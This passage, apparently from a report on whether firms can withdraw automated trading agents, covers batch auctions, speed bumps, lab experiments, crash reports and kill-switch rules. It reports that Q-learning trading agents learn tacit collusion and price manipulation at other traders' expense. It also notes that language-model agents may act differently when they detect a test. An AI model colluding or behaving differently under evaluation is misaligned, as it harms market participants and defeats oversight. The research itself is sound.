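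This is almost the reverse of the experiment that Budish and colleagues would like to see. It shows that a large modern market can run on batch auctions, but also that an exchange without local competitors may still prefer continuous trading. The timing makes the effect on costs hard to measure. The switch happened on the day the New York Stock Exchange closed its floor during the pandemic panic, when spreads were already changing sharply around the world. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore mix the effects of the new design with those of the crisis. Economists would need to compare Taiwan with similar markets that kept their rules, and even then they would struggle to separate the effects of the design change from Taiwan's experience of the pandemic. Researchers can avoid this problem in a laboratory.

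Cboe runs periodic auctions for European shares alongside ordinary continuous trading. An auction starts when a buyer and seller could trade with each other, and lasts no more than a tenth of a second. An investor who chooses the auction avoids some of the risk of sniping. But firms can still race in the continuous market, so the auctions don't bind all traders as Taiwan's did.

Their growth is also hard to interpret. Trading in Cboe's auctions increased rapidly after the European Union limited some kinds of hidden trading in 2018. Some investors may have wanted protection from fast traders, while others needed a replacement for the hidden trading they had lost. Cboe won approval for similar auctions on one of its US exchanges in 2021, but these are also optional and have not replaced continuous trading there.

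In theory, investors should abandon continuous trading once one exchange offers a cheaper auction. Cboe's experience doesn't refute this, because its auctions start only when there is a possible match, while the proposed auctions would run one after another through the day and display prices that attract trading from elsewhere. But Cboe's experience does suggest that offering an auction as an option is not enough to end the race.

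### Spending on speed

None of these studies measured what firms spent on speed, so any evidence of savings is indirect. Rain can't have saved firms much, because a network costs the same to build whether or not it works in a storm, and a firm that knows the rain will stop within the hour has no reason to dismantle it.

The sale of microwave data to everyone probably did more to reduce spending. Firms could subscribe instead of building their own links, and a private link no faster than the public service lost most of its value. But a firm could still gain by building a faster link as long as the others relied on the public service. The Canadian fee didn't affect this incentive. Malinova and colleagues stress that it left speed differences between traders unchanged, since it charged for the number of messages, not their speed.

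Alpha's original delay reduced the advantage of fast snipers but increased the advantage of being a fast market maker, so it may have encouraged market makers to spend on speed. To benefit from the delay, they had to notice a trade on another exchange and cancel their quotes on Alpha within about a millisecond. Fast market makers earned more than slow ones on both Alpha and CX-2, but Chen and colleagues found that the gap was about three times as wide on Alpha. Slow market makers also earned less on Alpha than on CX-2, because the fast ones took the safest trades.

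Frequent batch auctions have the strongest theoretical case for reducing spending. A fixed delay for snipers alone could also make a small speed lead worthless if the delay were longer than the lead. Evidence from real markets doesn't yet test either claim well. When investors could choose between a slowed exchange and an ordinary one, most trading stayed on the ordinary exchange. Kevin Sampson, then in charge of share trading at Alpha's parent company, TMX Group, told Markets Media that demand for speed bumps was close to its natural limit.

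TMX Group has continued to invest in both kinds of exchange. In April 2026 Alpha proposed hidden orders that use its 1-millisecond delay, according to the trading firm Virtu (2026), and TMX Group's *Alpha Receives Regulatory Approval Regarding for Introduction of Dark Orders* (2026) set their start for 20 July. A few months earlier, Ontario's regulator had approved a new ultra-fast connection for computers housed beside those of the main Toronto exchange. Virtu (2025) gave the connection's launch date as 26 January 2026. Although Alpha has had a speed bump for more than a decade, a firm that races on the main Toronto exchange still has to decide whether it can compete without buying the next upgrade.

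## Laboratory experiments and simulated markets

Firms rarely reveal what they spend on trading speed, and exchanges seldom change one rule at a time. Economists have therefore built small markets where students trade for real money, and others where computer programs trade with one another. The researchers set the rules, so they can tell what caused a change in behaviour. But nobody in these markets has dismissed a trading desk or answers to a regulator, so the results are better evidence of why traders adopt agents than of how hard it is to give them up.

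### Paying for speed

Aldrich and López Vargas (2019), in *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, ran an experiment at the University of California, Santa Cruz, to test Budish and colleagues' sniping model. They set up 24 markets of six people each. Trading was continuous in 12 markets, and the other 12 held a batch auction every three seconds. At any moment, a participant could choose to be a market maker, a sniper or out of the market, and software traded accordingly. Participants could pay a running fee to cut the software's reaction time from half a second to a tenth of a second. Each market ran for eight four-minute periods, and participants' pay depended on one period chosen at random.

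| Setting | Paid for speed, continuous trading | Paid for speed, batch auctions | Out of the market, continuous trading | Out of the market, batch auctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few price jumps | 56% | 20% | 15% | 1% |
| Many price jumps, few investors | 69% | 32% | 12% | 7% |
| Many price jumps, many investors, speed twice as expensive | 69% | 21% | 10% | 13% |

Batch auctions also cut the narrowest spread on offer by more than half in every setting. The model predicts that everyone buys speed under continuous trading and no one does under batch auctions, but the difference between people's choices in the two formats was smaller. A programming oversight gave the batch traders a clearer view of one another's choices, which may have helped them hold back slightly from buying speed.

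In the continuous markets, all six traders would have gained if nobody had bought speed. They could work out roughly what the others were doing from their screens, but they couldn't talk to one another, and as a group they didn't hold back. In the setting with few price jumps, the average trader spent about 67 cents a period on speed and made a profit of about 4 cents.

Anyone could leave with one click, which cancelled their offers and ended the speed fee. Some did, but this is poor evidence that a real firm could quit cheaply. Aldrich and López Vargas chose settings where between five and six fast traders would break even. By their formula, if all six were fast in the setting with few price jumps, each would lose about 12 cents a period and do slightly better by leaving. Participants also had no way to trade by hand.

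*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (Khapko and Zoican, 2019) reports an experiment on whether a speed bump reduces spending on speed. The researchers recruited 56 students at the University of Toronto, mostly in groups of three. In each round, the students raced to accept an outdated offer worth 100 coins before a computer cancelled it. The computer took five seconds on average, as did a student who paid nothing for speed. Students received 10 or 20 coins per round to spend on speed and kept whatever they didn't spend.

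Without a speed bump, students spent 75% of these coins. A fixed delay on both the students' and the computer's orders made no difference, as theory predicts. When only the students' orders were delayed, spending fell to about 60%, whether the delay was fixed or random.

The experiment's settings help explain why spending didn't fall further. The computer cancels at a random moment, so the offer has an 82% chance of still being open after a one-second delay and a 37% chance after five seconds. If it is still open, the students race as before. A fixed delay for students alone therefore works like a smaller prize. The table shows how much full speed adds to a student's expected winnings for the groups whose orders then took 1.25 seconds on average.

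| Delay for students only | Both rivals stay slow | Both rivals buy full speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 coins | 21 coins |
| 1 second | 26 coins | 17 coins |
| 3 seconds | 18 coins | 11 coins |
| 5 seconds | 12 coins | 8 coins |

Full speed costs either 10 or 20 coins. With no delay, students do better buying it at either price, whatever their rivals do. With a five-second delay and a price of 10 coins, they do better buying it only if their rivals are slow. This is consistent with the sniping model and contradicts the claim that a firm must match its rivals' technology.

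### Stopping the robots

In *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024), people could trade by hand and by robot at the same time, which comes closer to the question of whether traders can go back to trading by hand. The 137 participants in Melbourne traded a share that would pay 15 dividends and then expire. They could all calculate that it was worth 7.50 experimental dollars at the start and 50 cents less after each dividend.

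Thirty-two participants traded only by hand. The others could launch a simple robot that bought or sold at prices they chose. In seven sessions, they could stop the robot whenever they liked. In three, the robot ran until the end of the trading period once launched. In another three, they couldn't stop the robot and also paid a penalty if they didn't launch one in time.

People who could stop their robots often did. Each market averaged 11.2 launches and 9.4 halts per period. Robot use declined as the sessions went on. In the first session with stoppable robots, participants launched 35 in the opening period but only 10 to 15 per period after the fifth. Preventing people from stopping a robot didn't measurably reduce the share who used one, but the penalty raised that share by 17 percentage points.

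Asparouhova and colleagues found that robot users didn't earn more on average than people who traded by hand. Those who launched many robots but still did much of their trading themselves earned the most, although this pattern explained only about 9% of the variation in earnings. Someone who had used a robot in one period was 69 percentage points more likely to use one in the next, regardless of whether they had made a profit. This could be habit, or some people may simply like robots more than others.

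Participants in this market could each stop using their automated agents without an obvious loss, even while others kept theirs. But speed mattered little, since most periods lasted three minutes. Nothing locked participants into automation either, because they had practised trading by hand less than two hours earlier and could return to it without charge.

People relied on robots more when the robots were better. In *For Better or For Worse*, Asparouhova, Cai and colleagues (2022) gave 72 people unbalanced holdings of two assets, which they could improve by trading one of them. After each trade, a robot recalculated how much another share was worth to its owner, and it never made a trade that left its owner worse off. The average participant used a robot in 82% of the rounds that allowed robots. Groups achieved 84% of the possible gains from trade in these rounds and about 55% when trading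 only by hand. Practice may account for some of the improvement, because the manual rounds always came first.

Participants couldn't stop one of these robots during a round, but they could leave it off in the next. Few did, and the number of robots stayed roughly constant. But people did a growing share of the trading by hand in later rounds. They seem to have been learning which trades to leave to the robot, and so cut back on its use without removing it.

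### The cost of a weaker agent, or none

These robots also bargain for their owners, who choose whether a robot names prices or only accepts them, and how much profit it demands on each trade. In a version of the game with one buyer and one seller, theory predicts that one robot names prices with a large profit margin and the other accepts prices with no margin. The first robot's owner gets half of the possible gain and the second robot's owner gets a quarter. The remaining quarter is lost because the large margin prevents some worthwhile trades.

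Both robots are equally capable in this example, so the difference comes entirely from their instructions. If the second owner also told their robot to name prices and demand a large margin, more trades would fail. In the experiment, people set smaller margins than theory predicts, so they lost less from failed trades.

The weakest manual traders gained the most from having robots. The third of participants who did worst by hand earned 5% of their potential gains in manual rounds and 74% when robots were available. The best third fell from 108% to 98%, where a figure above 100% means a trader earned more than they would have if every worthwhile trade had taken place. Giving up an agent may therefore hurt a weak manual trader a lot and a skilled one little. But everybody in those rounds could use a robot, so the experiment doesn't measure what one person loses by going without while everyone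 else has one.

Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) added robots that no participant controlled and that looked for price gaps between two related assets. The robots brought the two prices closer together, but their profits reduced the human traders' earnings. The experiment does not establish that a trader could have avoided this loss by deploying a robot too, since more robots would have been competing for the same price gaps.

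Robots do not always outperform human traders. In *Speed traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020) found that low-latency algorithms have pitfalls in several kinds of market. A UK government review, *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, argues that robots' advantage over people in early experiments may have come from the experiments' artificial design. If so, those experiments exaggerate how much a firm would lose by returning to human traders, at least where people have time to think.

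### How algorithms learn not to compete

Agents can also raise one another's profits, which would give firms another reason to keep them running. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, summarises two working papers from 2025 written with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. Their agents use *Q-learning*, a method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state of the market. After each trade, it updates one entry:

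new value = (1 − w) × old value + w × (profit just earned + estimated value of later profits)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, determines how much a new experience counts. The program usually picks the action with the highest value but sometimes tries another, which it does less often over time.

In the simulations, several agents receive early information about what an asset is worth. If each one trades heavily, they move the price against one another and reduce all their profits, whereas a cartel would trade less and earn more. The agents can't communicate and nobody tells them to cooperate, but they often earn profits above the competitive level. This happens when there is very little random trading in the market or a lot of it, but not in between.

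In a hypothetical example, two agents earn 8 each if both trade cautiously and 5 each if both trade aggressively. If only one is aggressive, it earns 10 and the other earns 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single round both should be aggressive.

When there is little random trading, an unusual price means that somebody has traded aggressively. Suppose each agent has learned to respond to such a price by trading aggressively for three rounds. An agent that trades aggressively first gains 2 once, then earns 5 instead of 8 for three rounds, losing 9 in total. After this happens a few times, its table gives aggressive trading a lower value than cautious trading.

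When random trading is heavy, agents can no longer tell from prices what the other did, and they reach a similar result by mistake, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". Suppose an agent that trades aggressively while the other stays cautious still earns 10 on average, but gets either 30 or −10 each time. If w is one half and the agent ignores later profits, a single bad result lowers its estimate of aggressive trading from 10 to 0, so cautious trading, at 8, looks better. If the agent has almost stopped experimenting, it may never find out that 0 was too low. A lucky result causes only a brief error in the other direction, because the agent keeps trading aggressively and soon corrects its estimate.

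The two mechanisms would affect a firm's decision to withdraw its agent in opposite ways. If agents punish aggressive trading, a firm that replaced its agent with a person who competed hard would be punished and lose the higher profits. If agents have only learned to avoid aggressive trading, they wouldn't punish that person, who could earn 10 a round instead of 8, so collusion among rivals' agents would give the firm a reason to replace its own. Goldstein's simulations don't test either possibility, because an algorithm plays every informed trader.

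The agents profit at other people's expense by holding back their trades, as exchanges do by continuing to sell speed. Prices then contain less information, and it becomes harder to trade without moving them. With a more advanced form of Q-learning that lets them plan ahead, the agents also learn to push a price above the asset's value and sell to traders who follow trends. Competition authorities usually look for communication or intent before acting against collusion, but these agents can collude without either.

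### A brake outside the model

AI agents built on language models already trade with real money. The US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with such agents by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). A language model takes time to process a situation and respond, so an agent that can stop only by consulting its model may stop too late. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Of the seven designs with published code, none enforces a loss limit outside the model.

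To estimate the cost of these gaps, Wang and Saxena first gave three language models shares and a fake news headline. All three sold everything, and did so again after reading the fake press release that in 2000 wiped $2.2 billion off the value of Emulex, a US technology company, in 16 minutes. The researchers then put hundreds of agents that made the same decisions into a simulated market.

| Test with 400 agents | Without outside controls | With a fast stop and hard loss limits |
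|---|---|---|
| One fake headline | Market crashed in every run | No crash caused by the headline |
| A crash like that of 2010, with agents that sell when prices fall | Fall deepened from 9.2% to 17.3% | No added fall |

The fast stop, which freezes an agent's orders, and the loss limits both work outside the model. The results held in 15 variations of the test. The simulated market also had the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large companies' shares when prices move too far, but the pause didn't start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. All the agents sold their whole holdings within a single decision cycle, which may have been too quick to trigger the pause.

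In this simulation, controls that a firm can install on its own agents worked where a coordinated halt did not. But a firm might hesitate to install them if its rivals had none. If its agent freezes after a false headline, the firm avoids selling at the bottom of the crash, but if the headline is true, it is left with shares that its rivals have already sold. The simulation measures the benefit to the market, but a firm would also want to know how often each case occurs. The simulation also tests only an emergency pause.

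### Do simulated agents behave as real ones would?

People in any experiment might act differently if their own jobs and money were at risk. Goldstein argues that this is a much smaller worry with AI agents, because they can't tell a laboratory from a real market. Researchers can also repeat a simulation thousands of times, while Aldrich and López Vargas had only four markets for each combination of setting and market design.

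The argument is partly right for a Q-learning agent, which updates its table in the same way whether a profit is in dollars or in points. But for its behaviour to carry over, the real market also has to resemble the simulated one. Collusion disappears at intermediate levels of random trading, so predicting it in a real market would require knowing how much random trading that market has. Firms also use different programs and replace those that earn too little. An agent that had wrongly learned to be cautious might not last long if its owner noticed a rival earning more.

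The argument is weaker for AI agents built on language models. These agents read descriptions of their situation, so they may detect signs of a test and act differently. Changing their instructions can also change their behavior.

Simulations often leave out ordinary features of trading. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 AI trading systems that researchers had tested in simulations, on past data or in live markets. Only 47 of the studies reported explicit transaction costs, and only 50 reported keeping the data in time order so that an agent couldn't learn from future data. An agent that makes money in a test without fees may lose money with them, and its owner might then switch it off regardless of what competitors were doing.

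Managers decide whether to withdraw a firm's agent, and they have to consider wages, customers and the staff they no longer employ. Testing even a perfect copy of the agent therefore wouldn't show whether the firm can withdraw it. Researchers could build some of this into an experiment by letting people grow used to robots, charging them to return to manual trading, and varying how many of their rivals keep robots. If people who gave up their robots lost about the same amount however many rivals kept theirs, the cause would be lock-in. Competition would be adding to the loss if it grew with the number of those rivals.

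## Crash reports: stopping alone and stopping together

Two failures in US markets led to detailed official reports. During the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, many firms separately paused their trading programs while prices collapsed. On 1 August 2012, a single firm, Knight Capital, let a faulty program trade for about 45 minutes because its staff couldn't find the fault and had no procedure for switching the program off. Both cases concern the emergency pause, which is usually the cheapest way for a firm to withdraw.

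### A large sale and too few buyers

Share prices were already falling on 6 May because investors worried about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund manager began selling 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades only on CME Group's electronic exchange in Chicago. The fund manager's algorithm was programmed to target sales of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

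This account comes from the staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures. Their final findings of September 2010 are one of three documents in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Trading volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. If two firms trade the same 100 contracts between themselves ten times, volume rises by 1,000. An algorithm set to sell 9% of volume then sells another 90 contracts, although nobody has become willing to hold more.

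*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined every account that traded the E-mini that day. It classed the accounts that usually bought and sold all day without building up large holdings as either high-frequency traders (the 16 busiest) or market makers (the others, about 180). Kirilenko and colleagues' slides for an earlier version of the paper give the number of contracts each group traded between 2:32 and 2:45:28, when the exchange halted trading. The table leaves out the smallest traders, who hardly affected the totals.

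| Group | Bought | Sold | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors who were net sellers over the whole day | 10,502 | 94,101 | −83,599 |
| Investors who were net buyers over the whole day | 78,359 | 28,694 | +49,665 |
| Opportunistic traders | 221,236 | 189,790 | +31,446 |
| High-frequency traders | 153,804 | 152,436 | +1,368 |
| Other market makers | 33,694 | 32,489 | +1,205 |

The high-frequency traders did almost a third of the buying, but bought only 1,368 more contracts than they sold. Opportunistic traders filled most of the gap between the investors who were selling and those who were buying. Many of these traders were probably buying futures and selling shares at the same time, which would have passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

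High-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days in the study. Shortly before the halt, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier in the decline, and the price dropped further. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The fund manager's algorithm had been selling about 1,050 contracts every 24 seconds.

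Most of the high-frequency traders' programs were still running. These traders accounted for 29% of trading that day, compared with 34% over the previous three days. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that some active traders partly withdrew from the E-mini. But the shortage of buyers there came at least as much from firms that kept trading and refused to hold more contracts.

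### Prudent pauses with a harmful total

Firms that traded individual shares were more likely to stop altogether. Many had set their systems to pause if prices moved too far, and the fall in the index triggered these pauses at one firm after another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* recounts that people at those firms then had to decide what to do.

They had good reasons to wait, according to the regulators' final findings. The prices on their screens might have been wrong, and their losses or holdings might have been close to the firm's limits. The exchanges might later cancel some trades. Suppose a firm bought a $20 share for $7 and sold it for $12. If the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the firm would have to buy a share at $20 to deliver to its customer, and would lose $8 instead of making $5.

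Some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and many left the market completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen so much that they could handle only some of the stocks they usually traded. People could therefore at best partly replace the programs, even at firms that still had staff who could trade.

Sensible pauses can add up to a crash. Suppose ten market makers are each willing to buy up to 500 shares near the current price, and investors want to sell 3,000. If all ten are trading, each buys 300. If four pause, the remaining six each buy 500, their limit. If a fifth pauses, the other five would have to buy 600 each, so they stop too or offer a much lower price.

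Each firm that pauses its agents makes pausing more attractive to the others, so pausing is a strategic complement. In Game B from the first section, firms kept their agents running because their rivals did, and in a crash they can withdraw from the market for the same reason.

### The five-second halt

At 2:45:28 the exchange stopped all trading in the E-mini for five seconds under a *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts or limits trading for everyone when prices move past a set threshold. CME's version applies to chains of *stop-loss orders*, instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down enough to trigger the next. If such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or about half a percent, the exchange stops matching orders.

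During the halt, traders could add, change or cancel orders but could not trade. To end it, the exchange matched the waiting orders at a single price, as it does when it opens each day. This was a batch auction, much like those Budish and colleagues want exchanges to hold all day.

When a firm pauses alone, its rivals have to buy what it would have bought. During a joint halt, no one has to buy anything, so a cautious firm doesn't leave the others with more to buy. It can check its data without missing a trade or having a rival trade against its outdated offers. New buyers also have time to arrive before the next sale pushes the price down. In the earlier example, if the exchange halted trading after four market makers had paused, and those four came back before the restart, each firm would again have to buy only 300 shares.

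Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied for about 25 seconds and then began to rise as more long-term investors bought. By 3:08 it was close to its level before the large sale.

CME Group credited the halt with the recovery. The timing supports this, and so does the continued selling by the fund manager's algorithm. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt and the other 40,000 as the price rose, so the market recovered without the large seller leaving.

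But we can't tell from the timing what would have happened without a halt. The halt certainly interrupted the selling, because nobody could trade for five seconds, but it is less certain that it brought the buyers back. Prices had fallen far enough to attract bargain hunters, and some of them might have arrived at 2:46 anyway. Kirilenko and colleagues ended their slides by asking how the pause had worked and why long-term buyers had taken so long.

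Other halts could provide a better test. The same mechanism had stopped E-mini trading several times during the financial crisis in autumn 2008, in conditions that the regulators' staff considered similar. Researchers could compare those episodes with falls that almost reached the threshold. They could also use simulations. *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010?* (Lee, Cheng and Koh, 2011) reconstructed the day in nine of them. But a simulated recovery would depend on when the researchers assumed that buyers would return.

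### The shares that kept falling

The halt covered one contract on one exchange. After 2:45, as the E-mini recovered, some individual shares and exchange-traded funds kept falling. The firms that normally bought them had already paused, and the five-second halt in Chicago was too short for people elsewhere to check and restart their systems. Small investors' stop-loss orders continued to add to the selling.

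When the serious offers disappeared, some orders traded at *stub quotes*, the best prices left. Market makers never expected anyone to accept these prices. A market maker required to keep offering both to buy and to sell could technically comply by offering to buy at one cent and sell at $100,000.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator cancelled these trades after the market closed, but let many other trades at very poor prices stand. About 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price, while some of the others traded at a penny.

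When a share's price moved sharply, the NYSE slowed trading by pausing automatic matching so that more buyers or sellers could arrive. But other exchanges kept trading the same shares at full speed, so impatient sellers could send their orders there instead. Some market participants thought this made prices fall further, because the sellers went where there were fewer buyers. Others thought the slowdown helped by attracting buyers to the NYSE. The preliminary findings did not establish which view was right.

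A separate rule let exchanges stop sending orders to a rival that repeatedly took more than a second to answer them. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges used this rule to bypass NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange that listed most exchange-traded funds. This may have cut sellers off from buyers on Arca.

A slowdown at one exchange among many is closer to unilateral withdrawal than to a coordinated halt. CME could stop all E-mini trading because it all took place on its exchange, but no single exchange could do this for shares. Madhavan's 2012 study, summarised by the CFA Institute, found that the division of trading among many venues helps explain the extreme price moves that day.

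### What caused the crash

The regulators' staff put the fund manager's sale at the center of their account. CME Group objected the day after the final findings came out. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that the fund manager made less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall.

These figures don't contradict the official account, because much of the volume came from firms trading back and forth. The 35,000 contracts the fund manager sold before the halt were about 7% of all trading in that period, but about 42% of the net selling by the investors in the first row of the table. The second figure is a better measure of the strain on buyers. CME also had an interest in defending its market, where the crash began. But its figures make it hard to blame the fund manager alone for the steepest part of the fall.

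Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, second by second, both on the three days before the crash and during it. Slower market makers normally did the opposite, but their pattern changed when the price collapsed. In an early version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile. A program can do harm in this way without malfunctioning or changing its strategy, if that strategy doesn't suit the conditions.

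Menkveld and Yueshen argue in another paper, *The Flash Crash*, that the link between markets may have broken. Normally, if futures become cheap in Chicago, traders buy them and sell the matching shares in New York, which lets a large seller in one market reach buyers in both. If those traders stop, the seller has to rely on local buyers. In the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, Yueshen reports that prices in different markets stopped matching just before the crash, and that the shares where this happened first were also the first to crash.

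Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Falling prices could have frightened away the traders who linked the markets, so the order of events doesn't prove which caused which. If Menkveld and Yueshen are right, the most harmful withdrawal may have been by the fairly small group of firms that linked the markets.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2011 and 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new NYSE programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

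SMARS still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg from sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. The 2012 update was meant to replace the old code, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. But a technician copied the update to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

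When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the new setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. It had no working counter, so it kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million.

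The trades also affected other traders, hurting some and helping others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight had several chances to stop sooner. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them as they came in. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit that the software didn't enforce. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which program was responsible.

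Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because the old Power Peg code then ran on those servers too.

Stopping SMARS would have interrupted a program that handled about 1% of US share trading. Customers would have had to wait or use another broker, and some might not have come back. But the fault cost Knight an average of about $10 million a minute. A pause would have cost as much only if SMARS earned about $4 billion in a normal trading day. If the loss had built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. Knight would still have had to sell the unwanted shares it had already bought, so only an early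 pause would have been cheap.

Knight's competitors didn't force it to keep trading. Competition may have mattered earlier, since a broker would want to be ready when the NYSE's programme opened, and regulators had approved the programme only four weeks before it did. But the SEC blamed poor controls, not the launch date, and fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to limit such risks (SEC 2013). Knight's loss was 38 times the fine, so it already had a strong financial reason to make sure it could stop.

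### When a pause does no harm

Regulators write long reports about disasters but rarely about ordinary pauses. The SEC's order briefly mentions two kinds of automatic pause at Knight. One of the firm's trading groups already used software that shut down some strategies when their profits or losses passed set limits. After an accident with test data cost the firm nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight also changed the system involved so that it stopped quoting as soon as it made a trade. Firms probably pause alone far more often than crash reports suggest, and most of those pauses may affect hardly anyone else.

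The Flash Crash is evidence that a firm can stop trading even if its competitors don't, at least when the pause lasts only minutes. Many firms left while others kept trading, and the 16 high-frequency traders in the E-mini made money that day, so competitors' profits didn't keep the others in the market. The harm came from many firms leaving at once without coordinating. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and neither involved a firm that wanted to stay out for months.

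The crash reports also do not establish how many firms can leave before prices collapse. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, about half of the slower market makers withdrew from the E-mini after the five-second halt. The price kept rising anyway, because long-term investors were buying about as many contracts as others wanted to sell.

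## Kill switches, circuit breakers and duties to keep trading

In the two years after the Flash Crash, US regulators rewrote most of their rules on stopping automated trading, and the European Union later wrote its own. Some of these rules let a firm or an exchange cut off one firm's programs. Others halt all trading in a particular share or across the whole stock market. Market makers must also keep quoting prices at times when they might rather leave.

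| Tool | What sets it off | Who has to stop | What competitors can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's order limits (US) | An order that breaks a limit | The broker or one of its customers | Keep trading |
| Firm's kill switch (EU) | The firm's decision | The firm, or one of its desks or clients | Keep trading |
| Exchange's kill switch (EU) | The exchange's decision, sometimes at the firm's request | One member firm or its client | Keep trading |
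| Price bands (US) | A sharp move in one share | Everyone trading that share | Trade other shares |
| Market-wide circuit breaker (US) | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 | Everyone trading US shares and share options | Trade other kinds of asset |

### Cutting off one firm

A US trading firm reaches an exchange either as a broker or through one. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which makes brokers check orders before they reach the exchange. The rule, which Nasdaq reprinted as *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, requires a broker to set credit or capital limits for itself and for each customer, and to reject any order that would exceed them. The broker must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. Its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

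The rule leaves the size of the limits to the broker and doesn't mention a kill switch. Suppose a broker gives a customer a limit of $10 million, and the customer's faulty program starts buying shares in orders of $5,000. If no single order looks wrong, the program can place 2,000 orders before the limit stops it.

The rule requires the financial limits to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a fast customer can't run the checks itself or leave them out. Each check takes a little time, and some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange without any, a practice known as naked access. A broker that insisted on checks could have lost its fastest customers to one that didn't. Once every broker had to run checks, none could win customers by skipping them. Unlike a trading halt, the rule slows all competitors slightly and permanently, though firms can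 still compete to make their checks faster.

The EU's rules on kill switches are more explicit. Article 12 of RTS 6, a technical standard under the EU's main law on financial markets, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, on every exchange it uses, including orders from its clients. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. Knight's staff did not know this in 2012. The article is in a chapter titled *Resilience of Trading Systems*. In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA describes an effective kill switch as essential to both a firm's risk management and an orderly market.

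Exchanges in the EU must have their own kill switch. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), also called RTS 7, requires them to cancel a member's waiting orders if the member asks and can't do it itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicate orders, or after the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading. US exchanges, including Nasdaq and the NYSE, offer members optional kill switches.

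The EU has been revising these standards. In April 2025 ESMA sent the European Commission a replacement for RTS 7, which Linklaters' *ESMA finalises rules on SI notification, the volume cap and circuit breakers* calls RTS 7a. In September 2026 the EU's legal database still listed the Commission's 2017 regulation as in force. According to ESMA's 2026 briefing on algorithmic trading, the areas where national supervisors have diverged include checks on orders before they reach an exchange.

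A kill switch lets a firm stop trading quickly, but the firm still bears the cost alone. In the earlier sniping example, ten fast firms each earn 77 cents per price jump. If one of them switches off, it loses its 77 cents and the other nine earn about 86 cents each. The firm that stopped also keeps the risk on any shares it already holds, because it can't sell them without sending new orders.

### Price bands for a single share

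US exchanges limit sudden moves in individual shares through *limit up-limit down* bands. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), most shares above $3 in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, two indexes of large companies, cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 10% for other shares above $3 and wider for cheaper shares.

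If the average is $25, the bands are $23.75 and $26.25. When the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins. The countdown ends if buyers take the offer at that price or the seller cancels it. Otherwise, trading in that share pauses for five minutes on every exchange.

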